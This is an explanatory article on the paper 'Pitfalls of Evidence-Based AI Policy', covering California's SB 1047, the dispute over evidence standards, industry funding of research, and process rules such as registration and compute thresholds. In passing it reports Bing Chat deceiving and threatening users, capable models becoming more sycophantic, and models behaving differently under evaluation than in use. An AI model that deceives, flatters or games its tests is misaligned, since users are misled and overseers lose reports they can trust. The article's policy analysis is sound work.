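# "Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" by Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell

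## The paper and the 2024 dispute over evidence and AI regulation

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), by Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, criticizes evidence-based AI policy, the position that far-reaching AI regulation should wait for strong evidence of the risks it addresses. Casper and Hadfield-Menell wrote it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's computer science laboratory, and Krueger at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. The authors accept that policy needs evidence, but they argue that if governments set too high a standard of evidence for acting on a risk, they will delay rules that would have brought that evidence to light. AI companies hold much of it and have little reason to publish what embarrasses them. The authors therefore think the first task of AI regulation is to find out what the risks are. They list 15 regulatory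 goals for doing so and judge that Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States could all do much more to meet them.

The authors posted the paper to the preprint server arXiv in February 2025 and last revised it that September. A post with the same title appeared in the blog post track of the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences. Casper and colleagues presented a poster there on 23 April 2025. The poster's abstract differs slightly from the paper's current abstract, in that it mentions 16 goals instead of 15 and omits South Korea.

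The phrase "evidence-based policy" predates the dispute over AI. In the early 1990s, Gordon Guyatt, David Sackett and other clinicians at McMaster University in Canada argued for evidence-based medicine, in which doctors choose treatments based on controlled trials rather than custom or the advice of senior colleagues. Tony Blair's government in Britain applied the idea to social policy later that decade. The United States Congress used the phrase in the title of the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018, which requires federal agencies to plan how they will gather the evidence they need. A health service or school system can try a measure on some people, withhold it from others, and compare the results. The dispute that prompted the paper was mostly about catastrophes, and nobody can run such a comparison on a catastrophe that has not happened yet.

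### California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, in February 2024, and both houses of the California Legislature passed it at the end of August. The bill covered AI models whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million, along with expensive adaptations of such models. It addressed "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The term also covered harm on the same scale from a model that, with little human oversight, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, as well as other harms of comparable gravity.

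Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, build in a way to shut it down, and write a safety protocol, with a redacted copy for the public. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause a critical harm and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. Each year, the developer would have had to undergo an outside audit and send the state's Attorney General a signed statement. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, according to the summary in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an entry in an archive of AI legislation. Most of these requirements concerned documentation, but the bill also forbade developers to release a model that carried an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm,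 and it let the Attorney General sue.

Four senior academics backed the bill, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. In their *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), they called it the bare minimum for effective regulation and noted that it did not create a licensing regime.

The opposition most relevant to the paper came from California Democrats in the US Congress. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024). She argued that the science of AI safety was in its infancy and that the standards, benchmarks and evaluations needed for compliance were underdeveloped, so the bill would bind companies to guidance that did not yet exist. She found "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause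 mass casualties, and feared that liability for other people's misuse would stop companies from releasing models openly. Eight members of Congress, including Lofgren, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom on 15 August. They saw "very little public safety benefit" in the bill and asked him to veto it, according to a newspaper report carried by Government Technology, *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*.

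Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth organisation that co-sponsored the bill, replied to the members of Congress in *Setting the Record Straight*. Gandhi denied that the bill would oblige anyone to follow non-existent federal guidance, and noted that the federal standards institute had published guidance on such models in July. Gandhi also rejected the idea that society should wait for perfect information about a risk before reducing it. The members of Congress had not asked for perfect information, however, and the quotation in the paper gives only part of their position. On 19 August, after amendments, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to the Speaker of the state Assembly that they still saw no sound evidentiary basis for the bill's core. But they supported its protection for whistleblowers and welcomed its new public reporting requirements, because these would show the models' "true risks".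 Two of the bill's leading critics therefore already held a view on reporting close to the one Casper and colleagues would argue for six months later.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. The paper counts him among those who objected that nobody had yet observed the risks, and quotes him as demanding an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". That phrase appears in his veto message to the state Senate (Newsom 2024), but his main objections were that the bill sorted models by size and cost, when a small specialised model might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored where a model was used. He also wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting, so the paper makes him seem more in favour of waiting than his message does. The paper's quotation joins two separate passages and adds the words "we need" to the second, in which Newsom was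 describing work already under way.

In a press release on the California State Senate website, Wiener rejected any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis. Newsom turned to researchers, and Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) named Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed the bill, as one of those who would help with an "empirical, science-based" analysis of the most capable models. The working group that followed defined "evidence" broadly in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), counting modelling, simulation, historical comparison and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, as well as harms already observed. Under that definition, Lofgren's complaint and Wiener's retort could both be right, since there was no record of mass casualties but tests and forecasts pointed to a danger.

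### Four positions under one name

Casper and colleagues group Lofgren and Newsom with several others who had asked for more evidence. They warn against a "one-dimensional view" of this coalition and against jumping to conclusions from quotations taken out of context. The warning is worth heeding because the members disagree about both what the evidence shows and what to do.

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants regulators to consider only marginal risk, the risk that AI adds beyond that of existing technologies. In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, Casado (2024) draws on the history of computing to argue that decades of law already apply to every computer system, including AI. Some later additions to that law worked, but others, such as demands for back doors in encryption, failed wherever governments tried them. Casado therefore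 thinks new rules should wait until someone can identify what is new about the danger. Casado also points to past false alarms. Many people called GPT-2, a 2019 language model, too dangerous to release, but far stronger models had since been in use for years with little effect on security. This is a fair criticism of the forecasters but a weaker guide to later systems, because the harmlessness of one generation of models is little evidence about a generation with abilities the first one lacked.

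"Marginal risk" also has no settled meaning. Casado defines it as a new class of risk that requires a "paradigmatic shift in policy". The academics whose article is discussed below use the term for any additional risk to society compared with tools such as internet search engines. If AI made an existing crime like phishing a fifth more common, the academics would count that as a marginal risk, but Casado probably would not. SB 1047 included a similar test, excluding harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from other sources. People can therefore agree that marginal risk matters and still disagree about whether a given bill meets that standard. Fortune (2024) reported that Casado, speaking at a conference, admitted to a venture capitalist's bias and hoped that academics and technologists would inform policymakers in future.

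In their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call it meaningless to estimate the probability of "AGI risk", the danger from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. They explain why in a July 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from records of past crashes, and astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from known physics, but human extinction through AI has no record of similar events and no accepted theory to calculate from. It is also impossible to check which forecasters are good at predicting an event that happens once or never. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore argue that a government that restricts people because of such an estimate is acting on a hunch.

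The argument that nobody can show the risk is ten per cent is a good one, and it applies equally to the claim that the risk is negligible. Narayanan and Kapoor draw a moderate conclusion from it, recommending policies that would be worth having whether the risk is large or small. Those policies could include many of the reporting duties that Casper and colleagues want.

Jacob Helberg, whom the paper describes as a senior adviser at a Stanford centre on geopolitics and technology, said that there had been no "massive evidence" of discrimination by AI and that rules against it were a solution in search of a problem. Discrimination can be measured now, unlike human extinction, so a demand for evidence is most reasonable here. This is also where others in the supposed camp disagree most plainly. In her letter to Wiener, Lofgren cited "ample evidence" of AI discrimination and faulted SB 1047 for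 ignoring it. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist who co-wrote the academics' article, told Tech Policy Press that a mass of objective mathematical evidence supports the concern about bias. A later study of hiring algorithms by researchers at Stanford, Chapman and Northeastern universities found racial disparities, as Lichtenberg reported in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (2026). More than a quarter of applications from Black job seekers went to positions where the algorithm's results were uneven enough to trigger federal discrimination scrutiny. Helberg's claim is hard to defend now, whatever its merits when he made it.

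### "A Path" and its milestones

The most careful statement of the position came out on 24 September 2024, five days before the veto. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 17 academics including Li, Narayanan and Pierson, wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks should meet a high standard. This condition depends on what counts as "highly committal", which the article does not define. Their reason for caution is that major legislation without a clear understanding of the risks may do more harm than good. Casper and colleagues also accuse five of the 17 of leaving out their ties to industry.

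Bommasani and colleagues close by proposing four milestones for researchers and policymakers: a taxonomy of the ways AI could do harm, research on the marginal risk of each, a taxonomy of possible policy interventions, and a blueprint for matching interventions to conditions. The blueprint is the most interesting, because people who disagree about how likely AI is to help with large cyberattacks might still agree in advance on what to do if a model shows a certain ability or a certain harm occurs. A legislature could then prepare without first settling that disagreement.

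Casper and colleagues reply that the milestones are easy to agree with but "unworkably vague". They say nobody could tell when the milestones had been reached, and that by some readings other people had already reached them. The AI Risk Repository, a database and classification of risks from the research literature, was available before the article appeared, and they ask what would count as a taxonomy if it does not. They think the third and fourth milestones describe what regulators do anyway. They fear that opponents of any regulation could keep citing such a list for as long as it suited them.

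This is mostly right as a criticism of the milestones. The article specifies no deadline, no body to declare a milestone complete, and no level of marginal risk that would be enough. The second milestone is the weakest. According to a footnote in the paper, any forecast of future marginal risk remains speculative to some degree, so a legislature that waited for this milestone to be completed could wait forever.

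It is less fair as a criticism of the article. In another footnote, Casper and colleagues concede that Bommasani and colleagues also called for a registry of models, evaluations, incident reporting and monitoring, and object only that they gave regulators no particular role in any of it. That objection is accurate. The article suggests that a registry "might" improve transparency and doesn't specify who should receive developers' early warnings. This is a large gap, because a duty to report needs someone to receive the reports and someone to enforce it. But the article also calls for early warning systems as soon as possible, and it says that transparency requirements for advanced models would make risks easier to analyse. Bommasani and colleagues had named most of the instruments that Casper and colleagues favour, but had not asked for a law. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI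 policy* (2025), Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, a larger group with mostly the same members, went further and wrote that policy must also help to generate evidence.

### The evidence dilemma

The dispute reflects a difficulty that the International AI Safety Report, a research review chaired by Bengio and backed by some 30 governments, calls the evidence dilemma. According to its latest edition, of February 2026, AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. It says that policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The first edition, of January 2025, also warned that a sudden leap in capabilities could make it too late to reduce the risk at all.

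Lofgren and Casado emphasize the harm of acting early, while Gandhi and Wiener emphasize the harm of waiting. Casper and colleagues agree that both harms are real, but argue that how much a government learns while it waits depends partly on whether anyone is required to give it information. They accept that limited evidence can be a reason to postpone rules on what developers may do with their systems, but conclude that it is a reason to quickly adopt rules on what developers must document and report.

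## Why the authors hold that existing evidence is skewed

Casper and colleagues give six reasons to distrust the existing evidence about AI risks. Companies disclose selectively, some harms are hard to measure, and some disasters have no precedent. Researchers are unrepresentative, their field values performance, and the industry pays many of them. They conclude that a government that relies only on existing evidence will systematically neglect certain problems.

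### What companies disclose

Casper and colleagues give Bing Chat, a chatbot that Microsoft added to its search engine in February 2023, as an example of selective disclosure. It was sometimes deceptive or hostile to users, and it threatened some of them. It could do little direct harm, but they think researchers would have learned a lot from an account of the technical and organisational choices behind this behaviour. They say Microsoft never published one, because it would have been bad public relations.

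Microsoft did respond publicly, however. GeekWire reported the company's explanation that the trouble tended to come in chats of 15 or more questions, which could confuse the model. Fortune (2023) quoted the company as saying it had updated the service several times in response to feedback. In a later post, Microsoft announced a limit of six turns per conversation and a setting for the chatbot's tone, and in April Microsoft (2023) published a document on responsible AI in the new Bing. The complaint is fairer if it concerns the depth of Microsoft's explanation. Knowing that long chats can cause the problem is useful, but it does not explain why the company released a chatbot that behaved this way.

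One chatbot is also weak evidence about an industry. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes more serious cases, mostly from social media. Four Meta employees gave Congress internal documents to support their allegation that the company had hidden research on risks to children. They also said Meta's lawyers had advised researchers not to gather sensitive data, including data about children using virtual-reality devices. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy.

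A company can also skew the evidence without hiding anything, by using different standards for benefits and harms. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, in one study of Facebook's benefits for well-being, Meta's researchers counted a result as significant if chance alone would produce one as large less than 10% of the time. Studies of possible harm around the 2020 election used a stricter test. Votes for Donald Trump fell by 2.6% among people who left the platform, and chance alone would produce an effect that large 1.5% of the time. After a correction for the number of comparisons, that figure rose to 7.6%, and the researchers treated the effect as not significant. The correction is good practice, but the same result would have passed the test used for benefits.

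The best recent figures on AI developers come from *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies on what they make public. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. The 2025 edition used new indicators and added some companies, so the change in method may explain part of the fall. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. The index's compilers infer that these companies want to avoid a low score but see little to gain from a high one, which is roughly what Casper and colleagues would expect of voluntary disclosure.

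### Harms that are hard to measure

Developers can fairly easily train a language model not to insult a demographic group, but the model may still describe members of that group in subtly different terms, which is much harder to detect. Casper and colleagues worry that researchers will concentrate on harms that show up in a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. They add that many safety benchmarks mostly reflect a model's general capability.

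That finding comes from *Safetywashing* (2024), in which Ren, Basart and colleagues tested 26 chat models. They combined each model's results on a dozen ability tests, such as mathematics and reading, into a single capabilities score, which captured about 71% of the variation between models. They calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking on that score. The match was close for about half the benchmarks, which means a developer can report progress on them simply by building a more capable model. The correlation was 82% for ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge, and 81% for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

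The other half of the benchmarks complicates the argument. Three common tests of social bias correlated only weakly with capability, between -37% and 33%, so they were measuring something else, though Ren and colleagues caution that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. More capable models did worse on sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear (a correlation of -67%), and on a test of knowledge useful for biological weapons (-88%). Measurable evidence can therefore show risk as well as reassure. A high correlation can also reflect a real improvement, since a model that knows more may repeat fewer falsehoods.

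The models in that study are now old, but the worry about tests has grown. In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco argue that developers and their models adapt to what evaluators look for, so a model's behaviour in tests becomes less like its behaviour in use. Hiscott's *Smokescreen* (2025), an AI Frontiers article that restates much of the paper's case for general readers, gives a possible example. Meta reportedly submitted a specially tuned version of a model for testing and released a different one.

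### Disasters without precedent

The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before it broke apart on its tenth, in January 1986. Casper and colleagues say this record helped lull engineers into neglecting safety warnings, and that a narrow focus on past results could lead to an AI disaster in the same way.

Challenger's nine successful flights were weak evidence that it was safe. Suppose that every flight has the same independent chance *p* of disaster. The chance of nine clean flights is (1 − *p*)^9, which falls to 5% when *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/9), or about 28%. At the usual 95% confidence level, Challenger's record therefore ruled out only failure rates above about 28% per flight. The whole fleet had made 24 earlier flights, which lowers the limit to about 12%. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100 would have taken 299 clean flights.

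These are upper limits, and the real danger may have been much lower. The shuttle programme eventually lost two orbiters in 135 flights, a rate of about 1.5%. But nobody could have learned that from the record available in January 1986.

For AI, the answer depends on what counts as a flight. If every conversation counts, the limit is tiny, because people have had billions of them without mass casualties. The limit is closer to the shuttle's if only a new generation of models counts, since there have been few of those. Counting generations suits dangers that come from new abilities.

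The history of Challenger supports the paper less than the arithmetic does. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, had seen hot gas damage the rubber seals on earlier flights. The night before the launch they advised against flying in the cold, and managers overruled them. There was plenty of evidence of danger, but it consisted of near misses and engineering judgment. Challenger therefore supports a broad definition of evidence, like the one California's working group later adopted, more than it supports acting where evidence is missing.

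### Who does the research, and what they value

Casper and colleagues describe AI research as dominated by White and Asian, English-speaking men and concentrated in a handful of countries. They illustrate the consequences with India, which has 22 official languages, a history of caste and more religious conflict, while Western work on fairness deals mostly with race and gender. Hiscott cites a 2022 study in which programs that judge the sentiment of a text gave results that varied with regional, religious and caste identities. This is a convincing example of a harm that a Western laboratory could miss. However, Google researchers did much of the work on India that the paper cites, so a company facing regulation helped to expose the gap.

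The paper relies on *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* by Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) for evidence about the field's values. They took the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, and annotated more than 3,500 sentences by hand to record which qualities each paper presented as desirable. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, the ability to generalise in 89% and efficiency in 84%. None mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. One paper discussed possible negative effects, another mentioned that there might be some, and the other 98 did neither.

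Casper and colleagues conclude that the field may be predisposed to produce evidence that highlights AI's benefits over its harms. Birhane and colleagues' study supports this only indirectly. They deliberately chose influential papers instead of a random sample, and many influential papers present a method, such as a faster way to train a network, and had no particular harm to report. The results show what the field rewarded, but not whether researchers who do study harms find too few. The results are also dated, since NeurIPS began asking authors for statements on broader impact in 2020.

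*Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) later extended the approach to other parts of computer science. It derived ten common values from 100 sampled abstracts, including societal implications and a category for fairness, bias, privacy and ethics. These values were common enough to need their own categories, though that does not mean they are frequent.

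### Industry money

The paper cites figures on professors' financial ties to industry from Abdalla and Abdalla (2020). *The Grey Hoodie Project* examined the published CVs and websites of 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for any financial tie to one of 14 large technology companies, including a student fellowship, an internship or a consulting job at any stage of a career. It could determine whether 148 of the professors had a tie, and 125 of them (84%) did. Among those who had published on AI ethics, 32 of 33 had one.

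The share of all 267 professors with ties would be 47% if none of the 119 whose ties remained unknown had one, and 91% if all of them did. For direct grants or awards to the professors themselves, the figure was 77 of 149, or 52%. Abdalla and Abdalla warn that their findings do not generalise to all academics, because elite universities attract more of this money. Casper and colleagues nevertheless write in a caption that the large majority of computer science academics have had such funding or jobs. Hiscott repeats the shares for AI and ethics faculty, 88% and 97%, without saying that they exclude everyone whose funding was unknown.

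Newer studies give very different numbers, mainly because they count different things. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) covers about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences and counts only company funding that a paper acknowledged. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examines 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for authors' recent ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft.

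| Study | Sample | What counts as a tie | Share with a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdalla and Abdalla | 148 professors at four universities | Any grant, student funding or job, ever | 84% |
| Birhane and colleagues | Highly cited papers, 2018 and 2019 | A company among the authors' employers or funders | 79% |
| Bak-Coleman and colleagues | 295 papers on social media | Funding, joint work or a job in the past three to five years | 49% |
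| Gnewuch and Ruas | AI conference papers, 2018–2022 | Company funding acknowledged in the paper | 10% |

The lowest figure is a minimum, since authors do not acknowledge everything. In social media research, Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that only 20% of papers disclosed an industry tie anywhere in the text. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had ties that the journals' rules covered. Ten percent of the authors accounted for 79% of the years of company support. Industry-linked papers also get more attention. In AI, Gnewuch and Ruas found that 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 2% of papers without funding.

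None of these studies shows that AI researchers with company ties reach more favourable conclusions. The nearest evidence is about which topics get studied. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found company ties unusually common in research on why people share false news, and unusually rare in research on how the platforms themselves work. This pattern would fit a preference among companies for funding research that attributes the problem to users, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they cannot prove that the money caused it. Funding can also skew research the other way. Ren and colleagues point out that researchers have a reason to present ordinary work as safety research when that appeals to grantmakers. "Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" does not include this kind of bias in its list.

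### The comparison with tobacco and fossil fuels

Casper and colleagues argue that industries facing regulation have used biased evidence this way before. They draw on *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), in which the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe campaigns against action on tobacco, acid rain, ozone depletion and climate change. Each time, industries promoted research that cast doubt on the danger and told the public there was not yet enough evidence to act.

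The tobacco campaign was the most elaborate. Abdalla and Abdalla recount that in 1954 cigarette companies placed "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers, promising to cooperate with health authorities. The companies also set up a research council, which by 1986 claimed to have spent over $130 million and produced nearly 2,600 scientific papers. Lawyers often controlled the grants. They rejected proposals that acknowledged nicotine was addictive and sought out projects that blamed lung cancer on something else, such as keeping pet birds.

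Casper and colleagues show how familiar current arguments against regulating AI are by printing three quotations with the subject removed and inviting readers to guess the speakers. In 1965 a cancer doctor testifying to Congress on tobacco wanted no action without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called the scientific basis for climate action "too uncertain to justify drastic action". In 2024 Lofgren and her colleagues wrote to Newsom that the risks of AI might justify a precaution, "but current evidence suggests otherwise". The paper ends by citing S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped run its campaign of delay. He later called a demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay" and thought governments should do what is reasonable in the circumstances.

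The statements are similar, but that is weak evidence against anyone's position. People who think a danger is unproven will use these words whether they are right or wrong, and removing the subject also removes the facts needed to tell which they are. The doctor testified a year after the US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer in men, so the doctor was resisting strong evidence. Lofgren was describing a real gap in the evidence, since nobody had observed mass casualties from AI. Green's remark has a similar limit, because a demand for proof is much stricter than a demand for evidence.

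Singer's case is closer to AI. In 1990 the physics of greenhouse warming was well understood, but climate scientists expected to need another decade or more to detect its effect beyond doubt. Oreskes and Conway write that early researchers on warming and the ozone hole predicted damage before anyone had found it, and that their predictions led people to look for it. This precedent fits the paper's argument for gathering evidence better than the tobacco story does.

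Another difference is that some leaders of AI companies stress the dangers of their own products. Hiscott concedes this but offers what the article calls a cynical interpretation, that the companies want regulators to see them as the only people able to solve the problem. That may be true of some of them. But if both denying and stressing the dangers are treated as signs of self-interest, nothing a company says could be evidence against the theory. Abdalla and Abdalla are more careful about the comparison. They admit that most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, that the damage from a recommendation algorithm is harder to show than a smoker's death, and that no lawsuit has forced these companies to release internal files, as lawsuits did with tobacco companies. They also say they chose the comparison partly to provoke a negative gut reaction.

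The examples also come from a list of cases where delay turned out badly. A fair test would include warnings that proved wrong. In the second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner reviewed 88 alleged false alarms and judged only four to be cases of needless regulation, including the US response to swine flu in 1976 and restrictions on the sweetener saccharin. This suggests that critics of precaution exaggerate how often it leads to needless regulation. But it does not show how likely a new warning is to be right, because Hansen and Tickner did not count alarms on which no government had acted. That rule would have excluded GPT-2, the language model that Casado cites as a false alarm.

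The comparison is strongest on what companies know before the public does. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that asbestos companies were among the first to see the damage to their workers' lungs, and that Exxon's scientists made accurate predictions of global warming from the late 1970s. In both cases the companies kept quiet, and the public lost decades in which it could have acted. AI developers also see their systems' failures first, whether or not the people asking for more evidence are sincere.

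### The charge against "A Path"

Casper and colleagues apply the argument about industry money to the 17 academics who wrote "A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy". According to Casper and colleagues, five of the academics had company positions that the article left out. Joelle Pineau was vice president of AI research at Meta. Fei-Fei Li was a cofounder of World Labs, Percy Liang of Together AI, Ion Stoica of Databricks and Anyscale, and Gaël Varoquaux of :probabl. In October 2024 the academics added a note that several of them had "unlisted affiliations" and were giving their personal views, but they did not name those people or the companies.

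The complaint is justified. A reader deciding how much weight to give a call for caution about regulation should know that one of its authors ran AI research at Meta. A note that unnamed authors have unnamed affiliations is little help. But the paper's phrase "conveniently hidden" is too strong, because Pineau's job and Stoica's companies were public knowledge. The omission also has no bearing on whether the article was right, and the registry and incident reporting it favoured could have created work for those companies.

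In July 2025, all 17 published a follow-up article in *Science* with three co-authors, and it disclosed much more. Its acknowledgements list Li's position at World Labs, Stoica's at Databricks and Anyscale, and Liang's at Together AI and several other companies. They do not mention Pineau's tie to Meta or Varoquaux's to :probabl. Pineau had left Meta about two months earlier, but *Science* asks about competing interests over the previous five years, according to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, and both ties fell within that period. The acknowledgements also list company ties for four of the 17 whom Casper and colleagues had not accused: Sanjeev Arora at Meta, Yejin Choi at Nvidia, and Sanmi Koyejo and Dawn Song at Virtue AI. In total, nine of the 17 had company ties, although some of these ties may have begun after "A Path" came out.

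## Why the authors hold that missing evidence favours rules on process

If companies and researchers produce skewed evidence, a government that merely waits will get more skewed evidence. Casper and colleagues therefore look for rules that would change what evidence appears. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it, for instance by requiring them to register a system, document it or report on it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition facts on the packet is process regulation.

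Casper and colleagues' central claim is that limited evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, though not always a decisive one, but is a reason to adopt process rules now. This argument assumes that process rules impose little burden, that they reveal information that would otherwise stay hidden, and that better information leads to better decisions. They defend the first two assumptions at some length and say less about the third.

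This calculation, which is not from the paper, shows how the premises work together. Suppose a serious harm has probability *p*, early warning would avert a loss *L*, and a reporting rule raises the chance of early warning by *q*. The rule is worthwhile if *p* × *q* × *L* exceeds its cost. With *p* = 2%, *q* = 25% and *L* = $1,000 million, it is worth up to $5 million. If it costs $1 million, it is worthwhile for any *p* above 0.4%, so people who disagree widely about the danger could agree on the rule. A ban that costs $100 million would be worthwhile only if *p* were above 10%, even if it were certain to prevent the harm.

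The weak point is *q*. If the reports reveal almost nothing, say *q* = 0.1%, the same rule is worth only $20,000.

The two kinds of rule are also harder to separate than the food example suggests. Requiring developers to test a model before release is process regulation, but requiring the model to pass the test is substantive regulation. SB 1047 contained both kinds. By the paper's reasoning, limited evidence was a fair argument against the bill's ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, but not against its documentation requirements.

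### The 15 objectives

Casper and colleagues list 15 regulatory goals and call each one "process-based and fully risk-agnostic", meaning that its value does not depend on which AI risk turns out to matter. The first goal concerns institutions, the next nine concern documentation, the next two accountability, and the last three risk-mitigation practices.

| Group | Objective | Process-based and neutral between risks? |
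|---|---|---|
| Institutions | 1. Institutes that study risks, evaluate systems and recommend good practice | Neutral, but binds no developer |
| Documentation | 2. Registration of frontier systems, released or not | Yes |
| | 3. Description of intended uses, behaviour and scale | Yes |
| | 4. Internal risk assessments | Process, but somebody must choose the risks |
| | 5. Independent risk assessments, and a record of any protections for outside testers | Process, but somebody must choose the risks |
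| | 6. Report on risks to society and efforts to reduce them | Yes, unless regulators can reject the efforts as inadequate |
| | 7. Monitoring after release, with periodic reports | Process, but somebody must choose what to monitor |
| | 8. Outline of security measures | Process, aimed mainly at theft and leaks |
| | 9. Record of computing power, its providers and location | Yes |
| | 10. Record of any shutdown procedures | Process, aimed mainly at loss of control |
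| Accountability | 11. Full documents for authorities, redacted ones for the public | Yes |
| | 12. Power for courts to compare a defendant's documents with its peers' | A rule for courts, which could set a standard of conduct |
| Risk mitigation | 13. Labels and watermarks on AI-generated content | Changes the product, and aimed mainly at deception |
| | 14. Protection and incentives for whistleblowers | Yes |
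| | 15. Timely reports of substantial incidents | Process, but depends on what counts as an incident |

Most of the list is process regulation in the paper's sense, and some of its requirements are weaker than they sound. For example, a developer with no way to shut down its system could satisfy the tenth objective by stating so in writing. The claim of neutrality is harder to accept, because a legislature that asks about shutdown procedures has already judged loss of control worth asking about, and one that requires watermarks has made a similar judgment about forgery. The list is neutral about how large each risk is, which is a more modest claim but still useful.

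The whistleblower objective is too narrow for the argument, because it covers only people who report violations of the regulations. If those regulations mostly require paperwork, an employee who sees a danger that the company has documented correctly would have no violation to report.

### Compute thresholds

If frontier systems must be registered, regulators need a way to decide which systems count. Governments have mostly used a compute threshold, which applies legal duties to systems trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold is 10^25 operations in the EU's AI Act and was 10^26 in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Casper and colleagues concede that computing power and cost can be poor proxies for danger, and that a rule against deploying certain models would need careful cost-benefit analysis. But for registration,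 they write, the downside is that some companies do more paperwork than regulators intended, which they consider practically negligible compared with the risks of AI.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell cite Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) both for the weakness of compute thresholds and to defend them, and it supports both points. Heim and Koessler recommend training compute as a first filter because regulators can measure it early and outsiders can verify it, but they warn against using it alone to choose safety measures. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly accepts compute as a trigger for scrutiny, but not as a test of whether a risky activity may go ahead.

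Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, doubts that any fixed compute threshold can work, because better data and training methods let small models overtake large ones. Aya 23, a language model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), easily outperformed BLOOM, which had 176 billion. This example is weaker than it looks, because training compute also depends on the amount of training data, so a small model trained on a great deal of data can still use a lot of compute. Hooker argues more convincingly that no government had justified its choice of number, that the laws did not fully specify how to count operations, and that harms such as toxic output and leaks of private data appear far below either threshold.

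Hooker would replace the fixed computing-power threshold with one that changes with each year's models, and would add an index of several performance measures. The index might track danger better, but a developer could calculate it only after training the model, whereas the computing power needed for training can be estimated beforehand. This matters if a government wants to know about a system before it exists.

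The paper's defence considers only the companies that a threshold catches by mistake. For a rule meant to produce evidence, the systems it misses are a worse problem, because regulators would learn nothing about them and might take the lack of information as reassurance. This problem has grown as developers have found ways to get more out of a model after training, for instance by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that existing thresholds don't count the computing power used after training. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that works longer on each answer. Ansari still thinks thresholds are useful as a first screen.

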